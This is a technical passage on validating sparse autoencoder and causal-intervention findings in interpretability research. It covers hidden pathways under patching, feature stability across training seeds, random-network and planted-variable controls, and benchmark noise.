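One possible check is to compare the patch's effect with that of replacing the whole activation. A much larger effect from the patch is suspicious. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from the earlier paper in which patching one direction in a multilayer perceptron reduced the model's preference for the original answer by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%. But in the worked example the two effects are equal, so the check does not reveal a problem. *Whose Effect Is It?*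 also notes that a direction the 2023 paper accepted as faithful had a larger effect than whole-activation patching.

The size of the edit isn't a reliable warning either. Patching along one direction never moves the activation further than replacing all of it would, so the patched activation can have an ordinary length.

Activations outside the natural range don't always invalidate an experiment. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from pernicious ones, which can activate hidden pathways. A hidden pathway is any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affects behaviour after an intervention. Even averaging can produce an unnatural activation. If the days of the week lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, where no real activation lies. This matters only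 if later layers respond to the centre in a way they never do on real text.

The danger is greatest when an algorithm searches for a direction that produces the desired effect, because nothing in the search favours the model's normal route. Liu and Chen (2026) measured this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they left normal behaviour unchanged. The researchers then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. On a gender task where the planted pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways. DAS still succeeded when the researchers barred it from the subspace that the model actually used.

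As a control, an analyst can run the same search in a subspace that excludes the candidate. If the search succeeds there too, success alone is not evidence for the candidate. An analyst can also record the later neurons during an intervention and compare them with their range on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen's detector distinguished successes that used the right mechanism from those that used the wrong one when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A pathway spread over many neurons could be harder to detect, because each neuron might stay within its usual range.

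## Checking whether the same variables return in new runs

A variable that passes an intervention test can still depend on the particular SAE training run for its exact form. An analyst can check this by retraining the SAE from a different random starting point and looking for the same variable in the new dictionary. Comparing runs this way tests statistical identifiability, which researchers can measure without knowing the true variables.

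### Necessary but not sufficient

If two runs each recover a variable with an atom within 15° of its true direction, the two atoms are at most 30° apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.866. If the atoms are 60° apart, at least one is 30° or more from the true direction. For this reason, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nelson and colleagues, treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering any true variables.

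This reasoning assumes that each dictionary has enough atoms to represent all of the network's variables. If a network has 800 variables and each dictionary has 80 atoms, two runs could return only correct atoms and still share few of them. A missing match is therefore strong evidence that the dictionary is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the atom is wrong.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that an atom is right either, because both runs can make the same mistake. Feature absorption, for example, lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the starting point, so separate runs can all learn it. *Understanding Language Models 2* (Song, 2026) treats consistency as necessary for taking a feature seriously, but not as a full causal guarantee.

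### Matching the atoms

SAEs list their atoms in an arbitrary order, so the analyst first has to pair them up:

1. Remove dead atoms, which would lower the score without being variables at all. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) keeps an atom only if its cosine similarity with its own reading direction exceeds 0.1.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other.
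3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
4. Run both SAEs on the same new text and compare the values of each pair, either by correlation or by co-activation. Co-activation is the number of tokens on which both atoms are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
5. Compare the scores with their chance level.

Matching each atom to its nearest neighbour can pair several atoms with the same partner. Suppose atom A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with candidates 1 and 2, and atom B has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1 with the same candidates. Both atoms are nearest to candidate 1, but the best one-to-one matching pairs A with candidate 2 and B with candidate 1, for a total of 1.65. The other one-to-one matching totals 1.0. In large SAEs, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching usually give almost the same result.

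Researchers then report either the average cosine or the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7. The average can be high even when many atoms have no good match. If 70% of pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average is still 0.80. The 0.7 threshold is fairly loose. It corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so two atoms that both match the same atom can be perpendicular to each other.

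Atoms with similar directions may still differ in their effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends deleting each atom of a pair, comparing the effects on the output, and reporting both how many pairs pass this comparison and how many have a high cosine similarity.

### The chance level

Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The best of k random candidates does better, at roughly

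√(2 ln k / d).

For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16, a slight overestimate of the true average, which is closer to 0.14. The highest cosine among all 268 million possible pairs would be only about 0.21 by chance, so a cosine of 0.7 is far beyond chance. Two independent atoms that are each active on 1% of tokens would have a co-activation score of about 0.005.

As with clusters of atoms, an SAE trained on matching Gaussian data gives a stricter chance level than random directions.

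### What to change between runs

| What changes | What agreement helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | The atom is an accident of where training began |
| Order of the training data | The atom depends on which tokens came first |
| Dictionary size | The atom exists only at one level of detail |
| Collection of text | The atom reflects one collection's peculiarities |
| The model itself | The atom reflects one network's training run |

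Studies that appear to test the same thing may vary different sources of randomness. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that two well-known studies of SAE stability varied the starting weights and kept the data order fixed, while a third did the reverse. The third study's results are therefore not directly comparable with those of the other two.

### Different starting points, different atoms

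Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on the output of one multilayer perceptron in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched the atoms and the reading directions separately, and counted an atom as shared if both matchings paired it with the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of atoms were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

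With nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run had no partner in any of the other eight. That share was falling only slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

Unmatched atoms were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. An analyst who trains one SAE will therefore probably miss some interpretable variables that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition but not an exhaustive list of the features a model uses. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximation among several and to report their stability across seeds.

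### Different sizes, different atoms

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the dictionary size instead. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Their main test used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304.

Adding atoms from a larger SAE to a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. Atoms without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information that it lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 atoms had an atom for "make sure", and the nearest atoms in the 768-atom SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Atoms with a close counterpart usually increased the error, because the combined dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

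To test whether the atoms of a large SAE could be broken down further, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on its 49,152 atoms. The meta-SAE described each atom as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 directions. An atom for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, Germany and space, but also for electricity and for words beginning with a capital E. A language model asked which of five atoms matched a set of these directions was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

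The first test shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but their atoms could still be correct. The second casts doubt on the atoms themselves, and it fits the blue-square example, in which sparsity favours one atom per combination of colour and shape. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and related concepts could share directions without being built from them. The Einstein atom may represent a combination of variables, or it may represent a separate variable and lie close to the atoms for science and Germany.

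### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that instability depends partly on SAE design. They propose that researchers routinely match features one-to-one between runs and report the average absolute cosine similarity of the matched pairs. This average reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M.

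The average of 0.80 doesn't contradict the 42% from Paulo and Belrose. Many atoms can be unmatched even with an average that high, and the two studies used different layers and dictionary sizes. Song, Muhamed and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so their figure is an estimate of what SAEs can achieve rather than of typical performance.

Consistency depends on how often an atom is active. Atoms active on fewer than about 2 tokens in a million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while those active on more than about 27,000 in a million averaged 0.96. Pairs with more similar directions also tended to have more similar descriptions. A language model rated description similarity at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs.

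In synthetic data the true variables are known, so agreement between runs can be compared with recovery of the truth. When the SAE had 160 atoms for 80 true variables, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true atoms but only 0.77 between runs. The first average covers only the 80 best-matched atoms, while the second covers all 160, including spares that each run uses differently. With 80 atoms for 800 variables, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Low agreement between runs can therefore mean that the dictionary is either too large or too small.

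Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than SAEs with a penalty on the total size of their activations, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung mention different numbers of dead atoms as a possible reason for the conflict.

### The same dictionary with different values

Nelson and colleagues add that the values should be compared as well as the atoms. In two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of active atoms had an overlap of only 0.40, calculated in the same way as co-activation. Each SAE had 40 active atoms per token, so the two shared about 23. An analyst who compared only the dictionaries would overestimate how similarly the SAEs describe a given token.

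The near-identifiability theorem requires a small reconstruction error on essentially every input, in addition to restricted isometry and varied active sets. Under these conditions, the mismatch between runs shrinks to zero as the error does. But the SAEs for Pythia left about 15–18% of each activation's squared length unexplained, so the theorem gives little assurance that the mismatch between their runs is small.

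The paper tries three changes to the TopK design, adding one at a time:

| SAE for Pythia-160M | Error | Cosine of atoms | Overlap of active sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| + negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| + penalty for poor restricted isometry | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| + encoder with several steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative values helped most, perhaps because one atom can then replace two that point in opposite directions. The version with the lowest reconstruction error was the least stable, but on synthetic data it was almost perfectly stable, with an overlap of 0.997. Those data came from a linear dictionary with the right number of active atoms, so the contrast may mean that real activations lack that structure. Nelson and colleagues instead blame the difficulty of training the more complex encoder.

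### Three predictions about size and data

Peng and colleagues' recovery principle is that a dictionary with too few atoms should still recover the most common variables. They tested three of its consequences on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on 90 million texts and used a cosine of 0.7 as the threshold for a match.

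**Common atoms should reappear in every larger dictionary.** In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 73% of the atoms for one model and 69% for the other had matches in all five larger SAEs. When the researchers matched atoms by the correlation of their values, the figures were 60% and 66%.

**Dictionaries trained on different texts should share atoms.** Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of datasets. In one of these pairs, one dataset contained the sources built from Wikipedia and the other contained the rest. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%, so similar covariances don't make every method agree. But PCA is an unusually fragile comparison, because directions with nearly equal variance can rotate freely from one dataset to the next.

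**Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific variables.** In three hierarchies (places, species and the first letters of words), average recovery at every level was highest in one of the two largest SAEs. In the first-letter test with 512 atoms, a single atom detected words starting with "a", including at least 88% of those starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 atoms, the general atom missed most of these words because each group had its own atom. The general atom returned at larger sizes. A looser limit on active atoms removed this dip, so too strict a limit may have caused it.

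Leask and colleagues wrote the atoms of large SAEs as sums of atoms from smaller ones. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, writing the atoms of small SAEs as sums of atoms from the largest. For example, the "ab" atom in the 2,048-atom SAE was approximately 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" atom plus 0.36 times its general "a" atom. Since the decomposition works in both directions, it doesn't establish which set of atoms is more fundamental.

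### Reconciling the results

Part of the disagreement comes from reporting shares instead of numbers.

| Dictionary | Compared with | Share matched | Atoms matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 atoms | Another seed | 42% | about 13,800 |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,072 atoms | Another seed | 30% | about 39,300 |
| Two embedding models, 4,096 atoms | Every larger SAE | 69–73% | 2,800–3,000 |

The two seemingly pessimistic results involve far more matched atoms than the optimistic one. If only common variables return reliably, a larger dictionary will contain more reproducible atoms, but they will make up a smaller share of it. In three of the studies, common atoms matched more often, although Paulo and Belrose also found some frequently active atoms that had no match.

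*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. It trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an atom from a chosen run reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Roughly half of the atoms returned in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. Removing stable atoms damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable atoms tended to detect punctuation and fragments of words.

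The unstable atoms from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, so they were not pure noise. If a variable fills a plane, different runs can produce different axes within it, and matching atoms one by one then misses the agreement. In a synthetic test with 20 atoms in one plane, those atoms reappeared only about 25% of the time, while atoms outside it nearly always did. But GPT-2's unstable atoms effectively occupied about 60% of its 768 dimensions, so rotation within small planes may explain only some of the instability.

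The share of atoms that return in a new run also depends on the amount of training data. In Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its atoms with one trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared 29%, although its reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of atoms in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting were still unstable.

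A direct test would be to train dictionaries of several sizes on the same language-model activations, with several seeds at each size and a suitable number of active atoms, and plot matches against frequency. The number of matched atoms should keep growing with size if the recovery principle is right, and level off if the extra atoms are mostly arbitrary combinations.

### Agreement built into the method

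Two runs can agree just because they had the same initialization. Archetypal SAEs, which build each atom as a weighted average of cluster centres, seemed unusually stable, but Brzozowski and Chung found that both runs had started with identical atoms, so the distance between their dictionaries was zero before training. When the starting atoms differed, the average distance (one minus the cosine) fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For an ordinary TopK SAE, it fell to 0.17. They recommend plotting this distance throughout training, because it starts high and falls when runs really converge.

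The same problem can affect public dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed, which may have inflated the matches an earlier study found between layers.

A large mean activation can also create false agreement, because vectors that share a long common component have similar directions. The average cosine among cluster centres for Pythia-160M was 0.36 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean and 0.002 afterwards.

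Other methods deliberately restrict the solution. *Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, ties each atom to its reading direction and improves agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The restriction is useful if it suits the activations, but greater stability doesn't show that it suits them. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with a penalty on total size had almost no unstable atoms but reconstructed less well than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active atoms.

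### Agreement across separately trained models

The same variable may lie along unrelated directions in two separately trained models, because the residual stream can be rotated without changing the computation. An analyst can avoid this problem by correlating the variables' values on the same tokens. To compare directions instead, the analyst first has to rotate one model's activation space onto the other's.

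The standard method is Procrustes alignment. Let the rows of F and F′ be the two models' activations for the same tokens, with the means subtracted. The rotation R that minimises ‖F′R − F‖ is PQᵀ, where PSQᵀ is the singular value decomposition of F′ᵀF. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free angles, so the score should come from text that wasn't used to fit R.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, ran this check on nine copies of Pythia-70M. In most layers, an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would. After a rotation aligned the two copies' axes, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in those activations. McCann concludes that the copies compute the same function in randomly rotated axes.

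High explained variance is weak evidence for shared variables, though. In McCann's smaller test model, the SAE also explained 94–98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Comparing the atoms' values across the two Pythia copies is more informative. With the same SAE applied to both, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and 0.25–0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The copies share some structure, but a rotation alone doesn't make the values of most individual atoms match closely.

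Separately trained SAEs for the different copies had matching atoms with an average cosine of 0.91–0.93 without any rotation, which is puzzling. If the axes differ by a random rotation, corresponding atoms should have cosines near zero, and the best chance match should be below 0.2. A shared starting point for the SAEs could produce this pattern, so the comparison needs repeating with different starting points.

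Shared text and architecture could also produce agreement by themselves. They don't seem to be enough within a single network, since the share of stable atoms collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across models, two atoms may correlate only because both respond to the same word. To remove this effect, researchers can subtract each atom's average value for a token from its value at each occurrence of that token, then compute the correlation. Any remaining correlation must come from how the two models represent the surrounding context.

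## Checking a decomposition against random controls and planted variables

Text can give activations structure even in a network that has learned nothing. SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this risk to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

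A control repeats the analysis in a case where the analyst already knows what the answer should be. Different controls address different doubts.

| Doubt | Control | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the network learn this structure, or does it come from the text? | The same network with random weights | The random network scores as well |
| Did fitting the dictionary find anything? | A dictionary whose atoms stay random | The random atoms score as well |
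| Is this atom's effect special? | Other atoms from the same dictionary, with edits of the same size | The other atoms have similar effects |
| Does the method recover variables that exist? | Synthetic data with planted variables | The method misses most of them |

### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

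- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings and output weights left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appeared, which breaks the link between activations and text

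A language model wrote a description of each atom from the examples that activated it most. The model then read new examples with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the atom. The score is 0.5 at chance and 1 if every judgement is right.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version with random inputs scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did worse relative to the trained ones. Reconstruction was often similar between trained and random networks too. The networks with rescaled random weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained originals did, perhaps because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A random control should therefore match the scale of the trained weights.

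Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each atom. They calculated the entropy of an atom's activity across tokens, which is zero if a single token accounts for all of it and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, but in the random networks it was usually lower and did not rise. One atom in layer 28 of a random network was active on the token "lat", whether it came from "latimes", "superlativeness" or "Dovlatov".

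The version with random inputs had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Atoms that respond to many different tokens and still have an accurate description are more informative. Heap and colleagues found such atoms in the trained Pythia-6.9B, whereas in the random versions the descriptions tended to get worse as entropy rose. Gerasimov and colleagues found that agreement between runs also separates trained from random networks.

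### How random layers preserve or create sparsity

A random network still gives each token a consistent starting vector. If those vectors are sparse mixtures, f = Az + noise, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wf = (WA)z + W(noise).

A random linear layer changes the atoms but leaves the values z the same. A variable for a rare word therefore stays just as rare, and an SAE can still find it.

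Nonlinear layers may also create sparsity. A ReLU sets a zero-mean Gaussian variable to zero half the time and raises its excess kurtosis from 0 to about 2.4. The next layer mixes these values, which weakens the effect but needn't remove it.

Heap and colleagues compared SAEs on data made from 512 sparse variables in 256 dimensions and on a Gaussian control with the same mean and standard deviation. The SAEs described the sparse data with much less activity than the Gaussian data at the same reconstruction quality. The difference was much smaller after both datasets had passed through a two-layer perceptron with random weights, because the perceptron made even the Gaussian data look sparse. It had a similar effect on a standard set of word vectors. Heap and colleagues leave open whether sparsity preserved from the input or sparsity created by the network matters more in random transformers.

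Gaussian data with the same covariance is not a sufficient baseline for showing what a network learned. Activations from a random network can be much sparser than Gaussian data, so a dictionary can beat that baseline without capturing anything that training produced.

### Planted variables that SAEs missed

A random network can expose false discoveries, but measuring how many real variables a method misses requires data whose variables are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues planted 3,200 variables along random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 atoms and set it to use 20 at a time, to match the data.

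All variables were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. The table shows the share of planted variables that each type of SAE recovered. Matryoshka SAEs, the only new type here, train nested dictionaries in which the first atoms also have to work on their own.

| SAE | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
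|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the BatchTopK SAE had atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 variables. Yet the three unsuccessful types explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right atoms.

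When variables had unequal frequencies, the SAEs found mostly the common ones. The most common 8% of variables account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The rarest half account for less than 1%, so learning them barely improves an SAE's reconstruction. TopK, which found 43% of the variables, therefore found nearly all the variables that matter much for reconstruction. This doesn't explain the poor results of the other three types, which also failed when every variable was equally common.

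### Whether the synthetic test was fair

Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 variables per dimension to match the 32 atoms per dimension in their SAEs for real language models. The synthetic test is still harder for an SAE that computes its values in one step, because there is far more interference between variables. Suppose every active variable has the value 1. In the synthetic data, 20 variables are active, and chance overlaps would give about 40 inactive ones a projection above 1. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. If those atoms were random and 160 were active, only about 5 inactive ones would have a projection above 1.

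Still, the TopK SAE recovered nearly every variable when frequencies were equal, so the test wasn't impossible. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives further evidence that training can be the obstacle. On different planted data, it started classical dictionary learning, which alternates between finding sparse values and updating the atoms, from the atoms of a TopK SAE. The match with the planted variables rose from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. A random dictionary started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

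The planted variables were also independent of each other, unlike concepts in text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, and larger benchmarks make it possible to check this claim.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 variables in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Most belong to hierarchies in which a child is active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Variables are also correlated across hierarchies, and a few are active much more often than the rest. The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 atoms, because an SAE for a language model probably has fewer atoms than the model has variables.

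They used an F1 score to measure how well each atom's activity matched that of its closest planted variable. The score is high only if the atom is active on most inputs where the variable is active and few where it isn't. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common variables, so the SAEs failed to extract some information that was available to a linear readout.

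Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick one atom at a time to fit what remains unexplained, reconstructed the data best but recovered the planted variables poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between variables, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at recovering the variables. Evidently, a more powerful search can use chance overlaps between atoms to improve reconstruction.

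Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on this benchmark. With 20 active atoms, TopK had an average best cosine of 0.64 with the planted variables and Matryoshka had 0.31, though Matryoshka did best in the original tests. The two teams scored recovery differently, one averaging over every planted variable and the other over matched pairs, which leaves out variables with no atom. The ranking of SAE types may therefore depend on the scoring and training settings as much as on the design.

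No one knows how many variables a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so no one can set these numbers realistically. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because its variables really are linear directions and an SAE that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a language model. For a more realistic background, an analyst can plant a variable in real activations by adding a random direction to them at selected tokens, then refit the dictionary and check whether an atom for that direction appears.

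### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

The true variables behind real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps every atom at its random starting direction. A soft-frozen decoder lets each atom move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at least 0.8. A frozen encoder keeps the reading directions random and learns only the atoms and the activity thresholds.

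They trained these on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens. In their main comparison, the baselines and the trained SAEs scored 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model predicts an atom's activity from a written description. Sparse probing here uses a single atom.

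Causal editing tests whether changing an SAE's values can alter one fact without changing others. For example, to make the model place Paris in Japan, the experimenter replaces some of the values on "Paris" with those on "Tokyo". A supervised step selects which values to replace. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving others, such as the language spoken in Paris.

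The headline figures come from different baselines. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active atoms in layer 12 of Gemma.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
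| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The soft-frozen decoder does best on editing but trails on probing, and the frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all layers and types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one atom and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, a non-significant gap is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

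### How much noise the scores contain

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated common evaluations five times on one public SAE for the same layer of Gemma. On sparse probing with one atom, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The trained SAE leads the baseline by only 0.03, so this test barely distinguishes them. With five atoms, the threshold is 0.012 and the lead is 0.05. These thresholds cover noise in the evaluation but not differences between training runs, which can be larger. In causal editing, for example, scores for the same type of SAE had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 between training runs, so 0.73 and 0.72 are effectively equal.

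The editing results from the other two layers are even less informative. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it never changes the target fact and always preserves the rest. In layer 19 of Gemma, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones. In Llama, the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.53. The baselines matched the trained SAEs in these two layers mainly because none of the dictionaries produced effective edits.

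Chanin also used planted variables to check the scores, by including a perfect dictionary in the comparison. Sparse probing scores broadly agreed with how well the SAEs had recovered the planted directions. But on one test of whether deleting atoms removes a classifier's bias, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, one of the tests Liu and Han used to compare ICA with SAEs, had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery at the test's usual setting, so ICA's advantage on that test is weak evidence that its directions are better.

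### What the frozen baselines can still learn

The two decoder baselines are only partly random, because their encoders train freely. The encoder determines which texts activate each atom, and written descriptions and sparse probing depend only on those activations. An atom can therefore learn to respond to a meaningful set of texts even if it writes along a random direction. The frozen encoder is a cleaner control for these two measures. Only about 30% of its atoms had an interpretability score above 0.7, and it scored lowest of the four on probing with one atom.

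The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal about directions. An atom of length one that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a component of length

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

in any perpendicular direction. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a variable it started perpendicular to. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1.

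Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given variable having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out exact alignment with most variables, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough for an edit to work. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the component perpendicular to the starting direction to 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

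Comparing separate runs would probably expose the soft-frozen atoms. If two runs each turn an atom as far as possible towards the same variable from unrelated starting directions, the cosine between the two atoms would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Atoms from ordinary SAEs often match more closely than that across runs, so ordinary SAEs must learn more about directions than this baseline can.

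Comparing a trained dictionary with a frozen random one can also give clear evidence in favor of the trained one. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made this comparison on two sets of vectors that describe places on the Earth's surface. In one set, choosing 16 of 1,024 random atoms for each place explained 78% of the variance, while the first 16 principal components explained 70%, so much of the SAE's advantage over PCA came from choosing different atoms for different places. In the other set, random atoms did about as well as PCA and left 47% of the variance unexplained. The trained SAE left only 8.4% unexplained, and almost all of that improvement came from learning the atoms.

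Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs. This is fair, because the baselines show that a dictionary with severely restricted atoms can pass several popular tests, but they don't show that trained atoms are arbitrary.

### Matched random atoms

Random directions can be a misleading control for one atom's effect. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of attempts to suppress personal information, notes that a random direction is almost perpendicular to the directions in which activations normally vary. A random direction might therefore disrupt the model more than a learned atom would, for reasons unrelated to the personal information.

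The error can also go the other way, because almost any learned atom might look important when compared with random directions. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strong edits along learned atoms damaged 12.5% and 20.8% of unrelated tasks in two conditions, while edits of matched size along random directions damaged none.

Other atoms from the same dictionary, which Cho and colleagues used as controls, avoid both problems. For an atom a_f with value z_f at a given token, the study of personal information changes the activation to

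f′ = f + α|z_f|·a_g,

where a_g is another atom of length one and α sets the strength and sign of the edit. The edit happens at the same tokens and has the same size as it would for the chosen atom, and only the direction differs. The study samples 20 replacement atoms for each one it tests, and excludes dead atoms.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* shows how much this control can change a conclusion. It examines a small network that forecasts implied volatility for a large American stock fund. Implied volatility is the size of future price movements implied by option prices. The network's inputs are known financial quantities, so the candidate variables are clear in advance. A standard SAE analysis found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds, including the general level of the price, interest rates and moneyness (how an option's agreed price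 compares with the current market price).

The researchers then changed individual SAE values and compared the effect on the forecast with that of changing randomly chosen atoms. Only moneyness passed, with an effect 4.49 times its baseline. The other four families had effects no larger than those of random atoms. Linear probes could predict four quantities unrelated to moneyness from the SAE's values, with an R² of 0.27 to 0.49 on new data. The SAE had therefore encoded these quantities, even though changing the atoms that represented them affected the forecast no more than changing random atoms did.

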